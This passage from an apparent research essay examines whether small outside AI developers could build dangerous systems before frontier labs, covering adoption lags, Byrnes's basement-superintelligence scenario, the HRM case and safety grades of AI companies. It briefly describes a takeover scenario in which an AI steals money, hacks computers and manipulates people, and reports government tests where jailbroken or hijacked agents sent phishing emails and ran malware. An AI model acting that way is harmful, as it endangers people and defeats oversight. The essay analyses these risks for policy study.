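Buying the outside group is the fastest route, and it brings the unwritten know-how too. But a state programme won't sell, and a new AI lab that has raised a billion dollars has less need to. Researchers can also leave, as the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI.

Pilz, Heim and Brown judged in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that frontier labs' improvements spread mainly when employees change companies. Such moves may matter more now that the labs publish less.

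### Whether the lags are getting shorter

| Method | First public demonstration | First large system known to use it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention | September 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 | 24 months |
| Diffusion | March 2015 (good pictures in June 2020) | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | 85 months (22 from the good pictures) |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Meta's first Llama, February 2023 | 9 months |
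| Mamba | December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 | 4 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |

The lags after 2020 are much shorter than the earlier ones, but the table exaggerates the trend because it includes only methods that labs have already adopted. Labs have had eleven years to adopt a method from 2015 but only two to adopt one from 2024. If a lab adopts a neglected 2024 idea in 2031, that seven-year lag will appear only then.

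Some of these methods were also bigger changes than others. Diffusion was a new way of making images, and neural translation replaced Google's phrase-based system. FlashAttention and Muon can be added to an existing system, and developers have used Mamba that way too. Refinements like these should be quicker to adopt, whatever the year.

The lags have probably shortened. Developers now share open software and most of them build similar models, so a change that works for one will often work for another. Reasoning models also spread in about four months, although the labs that copied them already had strong base models. I expect a large lab to adopt a refinement in less than a year. For a change of recipe that published evidence shows to work, the record is consistent with anything from four months to two years, and I lean towards the shorter end today.

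### What a cheaper method does for the rich and the poor

Even if every developer adopted a new method on the same day, it would help them differently. Pilz and colleagues describe the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations, depending on the price of chips, and f_a turns operations into performance, depending on the algorithms. When either improves, two things follow. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the developers who were already ahead go further.

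The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues note that training a network to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They imagine three developers with large, moderate and tiny budgets. As methods improve, the richest developer reaches a new ability first, followed by the second and finally the poorest, by which time the other two are far beyond it. They conclude that dangerous abilities will most likely appear first at the developers with the most compute. If they are right, this greatly weakens the third premise.

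Suppose a frontier lab can use 10^27 FLOP on a training run and an outsider can use 10^25, a lead of 100 to 1. A new method then makes the outsider's compute ten times as effective. The table compares the developers by how much compute the old method would have needed to match each one's new model.

| How the gain behaves | Outsider's position | Lab's position | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold at every scale | 10^26 | 10^28 | 100 to 1 |
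| Grows with scale, as the transformer's did | 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 | 600 to 1 |
| Tenfold, but extra compute stops helping beyond 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 20 to 1 |

The second row uses the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer and the older LSTM. With these exponents, a ratio of 100 becomes 100^(0.093/0.067), or about 600. In the third row, the lab has more compute than it can use. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of limit a performance ceiling. Their example is reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now helps very little. A ceiling only helps the outsider much if the new method is far better than the old one. If extra compute stopped improving the new method at 10^25 FLOP in this example, the lab would do better to keep using the old method with 10^27 FLOP.

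The starting ratio is also unlikely to stay at 100. Cottier and colleagues found that the largest training runs at OpenAI and Meta grew about a million-fold in six years, while the average run for a notable system grew about 4,000-fold.

All three rows assume that the lab has adopted the method. Until it does, only the outsider has the gain, and the lab stays at 10^27. A tenfold gain takes the outsider to 10^26, still a tenth of the lab's level. To pass the lab, the outsider needs a gain of more than 100, the ratio between their budgets. Muon's gain of about two and the 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla scaling laws fall far short, but the transformer's estimated gain of 352 at the scale of 2023 would be enough. An outsider with a method that good would be ahead for the length of the adoption lag, minus the months its own training run took.

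The danger from an outsider depends more on the level it reaches than on how far it trails the large labs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the equivalent of 5 × 10^27 FLOP with the old method, and a uniform tenfold gain brings a lab to 10^28 and an outsider to 10^26. The lab has passed the dangerous level, and the outsider needs another fiftyfold improvement. At the fourfold yearly fall in cost that Amodei gives, that would take nearly three years on the same budget. With distillation or a release of the lab's weights, the outsider would get there much sooner. The lab's lead would be larger by then, but it may not protect anyone, since some abilities favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

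### The chips are already there

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, a frontier lab could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

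Google Translate supports his view. Google had already built its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, when it launched its neural translation system. Wu and colleagues translated a test set of 6,003 sentences in 384 seconds on that chip, 1,322 on ordinary processors and 3,028 on a graphics chip. A university with the same neural network could not have produced 18 million translations a day.

His argument assumes that the new paradigm would suit the chips the labs have bought. Those chips are built for one operation, multiplying large grids of numbers. Dao gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion operations a second for that kind of work and 19.5 trillion for other arithmetic, a sixteenth as fast. A paradigm that relied on other arithmetic would leave most of the labs' capacity idle until somebody designed new hardware. It would also be slow for the inventors if they used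 the same chips, but they would lose less of an advantage because they had less hardware to begin with.

### When absorption fails

The simplest way for labs to miss an outside idea is for its inventors to keep it secret. All five methods in the table were published, most with code, so the lags are for methods whose inventors wanted others to use them. If a company or state programme kept its method secret, the labs would have nothing to notice until it showed results, and a government might never show any. The labs could then learn of the method only through leaks or defectors, or by discovering it themselves.

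A method that needs little compute, of the kind Byrnes expects, is the more serious case, because an outsider can build the dangerous system before a large lab takes up the method. Pilz and colleagues allow for a milder case, in which some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised models. They estimate that training DeepMind's first AlphaFold took 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

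Large labs may also choose not to invest in an outside idea. For a year, Google could have started work on attention but didn't, and every large lab passed over diffusion for five years. The labs had good reasons, since neither method could yet beat the established one. A new paradigm will probably also score worse at first than large language models on everything customers care about. If scaling stalls, Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion" before labs find a replacement, but they could take much longer to adopt a method that matures before then.

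Even when a careful lab adopts an outside method, others can still use it. When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it limited access to a small group of testers and blocked violent and sexual images. In August, four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, another diffusion model, which university researchers in Munich had helped to develop. Anyone could download it and switch off its safety filter, so OpenAI's restrictions no longer limited what the public could do with diffusion models.

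## Whether a small group could reach dangerous AI on its own

An outsider with a better method does not have to stay ahead of the large labs. It only has to build something dangerous before they do. The third premise is therefore a comparison of two lengths of time, both counted from the moment the outsider's method first works. Let F be the time the outsider needs to get from there to a dangerous system. Let N be the time the labs take to notice the method and take it seriously, and C the time they then need to rebuild it and train a large model with it. The outsider gets there first if

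F < N + C

Google took about a year to start work on neural attention and another year to put it into Google Translate, so N and C were each about twelve months. Labs probably move faster now, and for a published change of recipe, N + C could be as little as four months. An outsider whose method needs a frontier-sized training run is unlikely to beat that, since it would first have to raise the money and find the chips. The premise holds only if F is unusually short or N is unusually long, and Steven Byrnes expects both.

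### Yudkowsky's scenario and Byrnes's version of it

The idea that a few people could build a dangerous AI is older than LLMs. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As Byrnes retells the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that improves itself, and within days, weeks or perhaps months it goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning it figures things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. The system needs so little hardware that Byrnes calls it a "brain in a box in a basement".

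Most safety researchers now think the idea that a small group could build dangerous AI on its own is either very unlikely to be true or already refuted. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He defends the possibility that a small group could succeed, but he doesn't think its AI would need to improve itself to become dangerous. He argues that an AI able to do excellent AI research must already have a general ability to figure things out, which would make it excellent at everything else too. Self-improvement would therefore only shorten the last stage of development.

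Byrnes starts from the human cortex, which he takes as proof that a stronger learning method exists. He thinks the method must also be fairly simple, because the cortex repeats one kind of unit about 100 million times, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

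He then argues that the new method will need very little compute. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch with about a thousandth of the compute that went into the LLMs of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use ten H100s or so, which at peak speed would finish in 23 days, close to his own estimate of a couple of weeks. He bases these guesses on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he sets out elsewhere and does not defend in this post.

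Byrnes expects that little research would remain once the method did anything impressive. He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He reads AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario built around LLMs, as implying millions of person-years for the same progress.

Byrnes attributes this gap to how the two kinds of system learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves them less to learn from once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks a system that can reach human understanding on its own can surpass it with little extra work. It could also have more neurons than a human brain, run faster, and exist in many copies that share what they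 learn.

He estimates that F, the wait between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence, is two years at most and possibly almost nothing, because a single training run might cross the whole distance. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. There might be no product for anyone to notice in the meantime, because the developers' computing bills would be too small to require early revenue and their time would be better spent improving the model than selling it. If this is right, F is short and N is long.

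Byrnes expects that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. In mid-2025 he guessed that the new paradigm would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, and was sceptical that it would arrive in under five.

Byrnes's conclusion requires both of his guesses, about compute and about research, to be right, and one could be right without the other. A method could need little compute but many years of refinement, which would give others plenty of time to notice. It could also need few refinements but an enormous cluster, so that only a rich developer could use it. Byrnes offers more argument for his guess about research.

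### What Byrnes added in 2026

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, February 2026) looks at whether the history of LLMs supports Byrnes's view of how much refinement a new method needs. It describes two schools of thought. One holds that soon after people start trying to do something in machine learning, they get close to the most efficient way of doing it with the available data and hardware. The other holds that there are always a great many improvements left, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute. If the first school is right, a new paradigm would take off much faster, because its first working version would already be nearly as good as it could get.

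Byrnes belongs to the first school. Drawing heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that changes to the core learning method since the transformer have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes better settings such as the Chinchilla correction. He attributes the rest of the apparent progress to better data, software tuned to particular chips, and methods that let a model handle longer texts. Gains from tuning are limited because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity.

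He checks this against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from tuning. On that breakdown, seven years of work on learning methods and tuning reduced the cost by a factor of 12.5. But he chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it.

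Byrnes says that he is not remotely an expert on LLM training and that the comparison is not strong evidence either way. He first estimated the gain from core methods at three- to fivefold, then raised the estimate after readers objected. Even so, a factor of ten matters a great deal for a small group, because it would shorten a seven-month training run to three weeks on the same chips.

He thinks his own case is stronger than the LLM example because a brain-like method would not depend on training data, and its small training runs would let researchers test changes quickly. Speaking to Liron the same month, he still expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to superintelligence in a year or two, or less. In July he added a note to the 2025 post pointing to the new analysis.

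### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Besides wheeled suitcases, Byrnes's examples of overdue breakthroughs include Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and the statistics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

None of these examples is much like AI, where companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that money goes into LLMs, however, so it is weaker evidence about other methods than the total suggests. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that neuroscience is an old field that still has not found the brain's algorithm, so if LLMs stall, there is no special reason to expect a successor within ten years.

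Another reader gave the best reply to the commenter, pointing out that the amount of compute a human brain uses in a lifetime has only recently become cheap. By that reader's rough estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. In 2025 that much compute cost about $200,000, and the price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. Because researchers could not afford many experiments of that size before, the lack of a discovery so far is weaker evidence that none is possible. But it gives no reason to think that a lifetime's compute is enough.

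### Weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Byrnes's post, argued that nobody will go straight from an obscure method to the finished algorithm of the brain. He thinks researchers will start with a worse version, which they may combine with LLMs, and that it will first become useful on a very large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with far more chips will use the same approach to automate large parts of AI research.

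He argues that a simple core doesn't mean the remaining work will be quick. Someone could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, he says, but getting from that core to today's models took years. Computers also took many years to go from ordinary to expert human play in chess and Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

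Byrnes replies that weaker versions will exist but will not impress anyone, because a new method attracts attention only when it can do something LLMs cannot, and by then it is nearly finished. He also doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, whereas a model trained to imitate learns to repeat it. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's, and the next paradigm to the DeepMind programs that beat them.

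Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion from the Go comparison. The older Go programs were already strong, and DeepMind overtook them with the resources of a large company. By analogy, LLMs would be doing a large share of human work before a new method overtook them, and that method would run on far more compute than a small group would have.

Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain must contain many separately useful parts, and the genome has room for twenty or more. Developers who found only some of them might get a system that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker. A third reader answered that people copying a brain would not follow the order in which it evolved. The steam engine was developed in stages, but someone who copies a modern one part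 by part may have nothing that works until the last part is added.

Whether a small group could reach dangerous AI on its own depends largely on how efficiently the first working version uses compute. Byrnes asks what could hold progress back once a method is visibly promising. Greenblatt answers that the early system might need a thousand times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a while. The table shows how long training would take on clusters of different sizes, assuming H100s run at peak speed.

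| Compute needed | 10 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess, 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 23 days | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| A human lifetime, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 11 months | 3.5 days | 50 minutes |
| A thousand lifetimes, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 950 years | 9.5 years | 5 weeks |

If Byrnes's figure is right, a handful of people could train the system before anyone else had heard of it. If Greenblatt's is right, only a frontier lab could train it, and the group that found the method would need years of further progress to do so. Between these cases, a year would be enough for a neolab with 1,000 chips to train a first version that needed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of compute. Past experience mostly supports Greenblatt's figure, since first versions are usually wasteful, but nobody has measured how wasteful the first version of a brain-like method would be.

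Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. He defined it narrowly, as a team with fewer than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-resourced group. The third premise allows the outsider more chips and time, so 3% is too low for it. Greenblatt also estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden leap, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one before an extremely capable superintelligence. If outsiders made half of such leaps, matching the even odds given earlier for a breakthrough that replaces LLMs, the chance of an outside leap would be 5% to 10%. The outsider would still have to turn the leap into a dangerous system.

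Greenblatt also thinks the money spent on AI counts modestly against Yudkowsky's original picture, because gradual progress predicts heavy early investment and a sudden leap does not. He estimates that this evidence roughly halves the odds of a sudden leap, which would lower a 50% probability to about 33% and a 90% probability to about 82%.

Byrnes's critics also disagree with him about what happens after the training run. One argued that even a superintelligent program would depend on power stations, chip factories and long supply chains, and would need at least a year of real-world experiments to do without them. Byrnes thinks that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, bribe or trick people into helping it. If the critic is right, F is at least a year longer than an estimate based on the training run alone, and others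 have that extra time to notice.

### LLMs may get there first

If LLMs become superintelligent before another method works, how long an outsider would take hardly matters. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would never scale to superintelligence with any amount of extra training or tools, though he declined to argue the point there. Greenblatt put the chance at about 65% that LLMs would be the main route to AI that fully automates AI research, assuming such AI arrives before 2035.

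In February 2026, Byrnes conceded some surprise at how powerful LLMs had become, but he thinks open-ended progress requires a system to keep rewriting its own weights with good new knowledge. LLMs can hold new ideas in the text they are working on, but he thinks that isn't enough. If millions of them were sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data, he doubts they would invent new fields of knowledge and keep building on them, as people did with language, science and technology.

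Byrnes may be right about the box, but the point may not matter much for danger. When Liron suggested that this ability might not be necessary for taking over the world, Byrnes leaned towards thinking it was but said he had no strong opinion. An LLM that helped someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it didn't invent a new science. Byrnes's reply therefore gives more support to the claim that a worse danger will come later than to the claim that the first danger will come from a small group.

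Another version of the objection is that LLM agents will discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, comparable to PyTorch or a search engine, and adds that he would still worry about the world after the discovery. But this version matters more than he allows to the question of where a breakthrough would come from. The large labs can run the most agents, so automated discovery would probably favour them.

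### Rival architectures only match transformers

One commenter on Byrnes's post listed RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba among the existing alternatives that match the transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The brain's algorithm might also only match the transformer. The same commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets.

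Another reader replied that the shared bottleneck might come from the whole approach. That is a fair answer, since developers usually train these architectures on the same task, predicting text, and they should score similarly if their ability comes mainly from imitating human writing. Byrnes similarly argued to Liron that people dismiss research on other kinds of AI because it does not improve LLMs, which he compared to dismissing a rocket's heat shield because it does nothing for an aeroplane.

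The analogy explains why a promising method might look useless, but a useless method would look the same, so poor results can't count against the argument. Judging whether outsiders are close to dangerous AI requires a case in which someone made a claim that others could check.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, a small AI company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model had 27 million weights, far fewer than most language models have, and Sapient trained it on about 1,000 puzzle tasks. Sapient claimed the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles where the solver sees how a few coloured grids were changed, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Posts about the model drew more than four million views on X.

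Sapient described the design as inspired by the brain. A slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating the model's internal state. The model then produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it does not stop, the answer goes through the process again.

In late July 2025, the LessWrong post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* warned that safety researchers were ignoring the danger from this line of research. It gave about a 75% chance that a new kind of language model would match or surpass GPT-4 in language before 1 February 2026, with at most a tenth as many weights. To count, the model had to grow out of HRM or related work, and could not be an adapted transformer or a distilled copy of a larger model. The forecaster thought it would probably come from a small company such as Sapient rather than a frontier lab.

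The forecaster's main reason was HRM's efficiency. The next model on the ARC-AGI leaderboard, OpenAI's o3-mini, was by the forecaster's estimate 3,700 times larger and had trained on much of the internet. Readers objected that the two models were not comparable. HRM only did puzzles, and nobody had shown that it could handle language. One reader noted that AlphaZero, which also mastered narrow tasks, probably had about as many weights. Another pointed out that the size condition was easy to meet. GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion weights, and open models with around 70 billion already matched it, so the forecast depended on the new design.

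Readers gave the forecast much lower odds, and one put it at 10%. A related question on the betting site Manifold, about a GPT-4-level model based on HRM, fell from 12% to 9%. One reader noted that prices that low are imprecise because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a small return.

### What ARC Prize found inside it

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $148.50 for 100 tasks. The drop from 41% on the public puzzles was large but not suspicious, since a model merely fitted to those puzzles could have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which the foundation did not count as meaningful progress.

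Surprisingly, the model's performance depended much more on the loop that sends an answer back for improvement than on its two-module design. When ARC Prize replaced that design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the untuned replacement came within about five percentage points of the original. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the loop's benefit came from using it in training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher even when it answered in a single pass.

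The model also learned less about puzzles in general than the headline suggested. Sapient's training data included the worked examples from the test tasks, though not the answers the model had to give. ARC Prize trained a version on those tasks alone, and it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% when the other tasks were added. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen, which leaves it far from a system that can solve any problem it is given.

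In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model. It replaced HRM's two modules with a single smaller network of about 7 million weights and kept the repeated refinement. She reported about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The result fits ARC Prize's finding that HRM's hierarchy was not the important part, and shows that one researcher can improve on a promising idea within months using little compute. But the new model still only solved puzzles and did not use language.

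### What the missed forecast shows

The deadline passed with no publicly known model meeting the forecast's terms, and none has become widely known since. Large language models have come close to solving ARC-AGI-1. After ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, the forecaster had already said that the prediction looked less likely but that the line of research remained a concern.

A forecaster who gives events a 75% chance should expect to be wrong a quarter of the time, so one miss does not show that the reasoning was bad. It is still evidence for views that gave the event a lower chance. Suppose a reader in July 2025 gave equal credence to the forecaster's 75% and a sceptic's 9%. The miss was 25% likely on the forecaster's view and 91% likely on the sceptic's, so the reader should now give the forecaster's view about 22%. The miss is more useful for showing which step failed. A striking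 result on a narrow test did not lead to general ability, and HRM's first evaluators found that the feature its makers advertised contributed little to its performance.

The miss is very weak evidence against Byrnes's view. He did not expect the new paradigm before 2030, and HRM is not the brain-like method he has in mind. He thinks the right method would look unimpressive until shortly before it became dangerous, so he would predict a quiet year. That makes his view difficult to test, because any number of disappointing puzzle-solvers would be only weak evidence against it. A new method that impressed people and then improved slowly for several years would be stronger evidence.

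HRM provides some evidence about N, the time others take to notice. Within about two months of the paper, millions of people had seen posts about it, and ARC Prize had analyzed the model, retrained it in pieces and published the code. A developer with a working general method and a public benchmark score could expect to be noticed as quickly. Google, by contrast, did not act on attention for a year, so an outsider's head start would now be shorter than the older record suggests. Faster notice would not help with a group that published nothing, or with a method whose first impressive result came from the same training run that made it dangerous.

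## Whether outside developers take less care

The fourth premise is that an outside developer would take less care than a safety-focused lab. "Care" is too vague to test, but people outside a company can check some parts of it. A careful developer publishes a policy on what it will do if a model proves dangerous, tests its models before release, and protects its weights and methods from theft. It also gives someone the authority to stop a project and tells the public when something goes wrong.

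Good comparisons exist only for the large developers. There is very little evidence about neolabs and university groups, although the worry is mostly about them.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, with each expert grading only the areas they knew. They graded against a fixed standard, so every company could have done well. The institute averaged the grades into a score on which an A is worth 4.

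The table shows the overall result and four of the six areas. "Current harms" covers how the released models behave on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold up, and the company's record of incidents and military work.

| Company | Published policy | Overall | Testing for risks | Safety policy | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B- |
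| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five companies with a policy scored 1.78 on average and the four without one scored 0.64, which supports the premise that outside developers take less care. But xAI has a policy and scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold.

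The index rewards openness as well as care. One area covers published safety policies, and another covers how much a company discloses. Companies also get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not do. Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute accepts that it often cannot tell a company that takes poor precautions from one that says little about them. The "Current harms" area depends least on what companies choose to publish, and Z.ai and Alibaba did better there than Meta and xAI.

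Even the best labs did badly on who can stop a project. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no public policy to protect employees who report dangers. The index has almost no information on security, because companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights.

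### What governments found in Chinese models

Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies disclose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

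Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. NIST published the results alongside a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so the agency had a reason to choose tests that favored American companies. But the choice of tests alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

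Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks applied. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

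CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses in its own service. This is the right comparison for judging the risk of an attack, because an attacker can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but it may understate the care Z.ai takes with its own customers. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so good results on refusal tests offer limited protection after release.

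Weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. But open models are only about half a year behind in hacking skills, so their lower capability excuses weak safeguards only for a short time.

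Chinese developers have since become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. These steps followed signals from Beijing, including a proposed export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Whatever the motive, these developers are taking more care, so a published safety policy is only one of the things that can make a developer careful.

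### Neolabs have money and few published policies

Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was discussing new funding at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

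Some neolabs are doing the kind of work that worries people about outside developers. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to find ways of training and running AI with less data and compute. If it succeeds, many small groups may be able to afford the method. Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean and three other former Google AI leaders, raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments (Stanciuc, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, 2026). The company says its 43-person team has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August (EconoTimes, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026). Safety-focused labs treat the ability to automate AI research as a danger and test for it, and the institute's reviewers criticised xAI for having no data on it.

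METR's December 2025 list names twelve companies with a published safety policy. The closest to a neolab is the coding start-up Magic. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines, the open-model start-up Reflection AI, and LeCun's AMI Labs, which was barely a month old, are not on the list, though some of them may have published a policy since. A missing policy is weak evidence of carelessness, because a company with no powerful model has little to test. Still, writing one need not take long, because METR has drafted an example for developers below the frontier.

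Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how to report security flaws in its systems. It excludes safety problems with the company's models and gives an email address for reporting those instead. That is better than nothing, but it doesn't commit the company to any tests or limits.

Several founders started outside labs because they wanted to be more careful than existing labs. SSI, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh puts its total funding at $8 billion. Conjecture, a smaller start-up, has worked on systems that have deliberately limited abilities and reasoning that people can follow. Anthropic was once an outsider too, and it now has the best grade in the index.

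SSI's good intentions are hard to check. The company plans a single product, so customers and outside testers can't learn from earlier ones how its systems fail. If its founders misjudge a danger, outsiders may not discover the mistake until the system is very capable.

### What review university research gets

University researchers in the United States answer to institutional review boards, but these boards exist to protect the people who take part in experiments. Training a chatbot on text usually involves no participants, so a project that develops a new way to do it doesn't need a board's approval, although a survey of the chatbot's users might. Even when a board does review a project, under federal rules it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

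Conferences consider the consequences of research only late in the process. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work. It now uses a checklist, and reviewers can refer a worrying paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. By then the researchers have finished the work and often posted it online.

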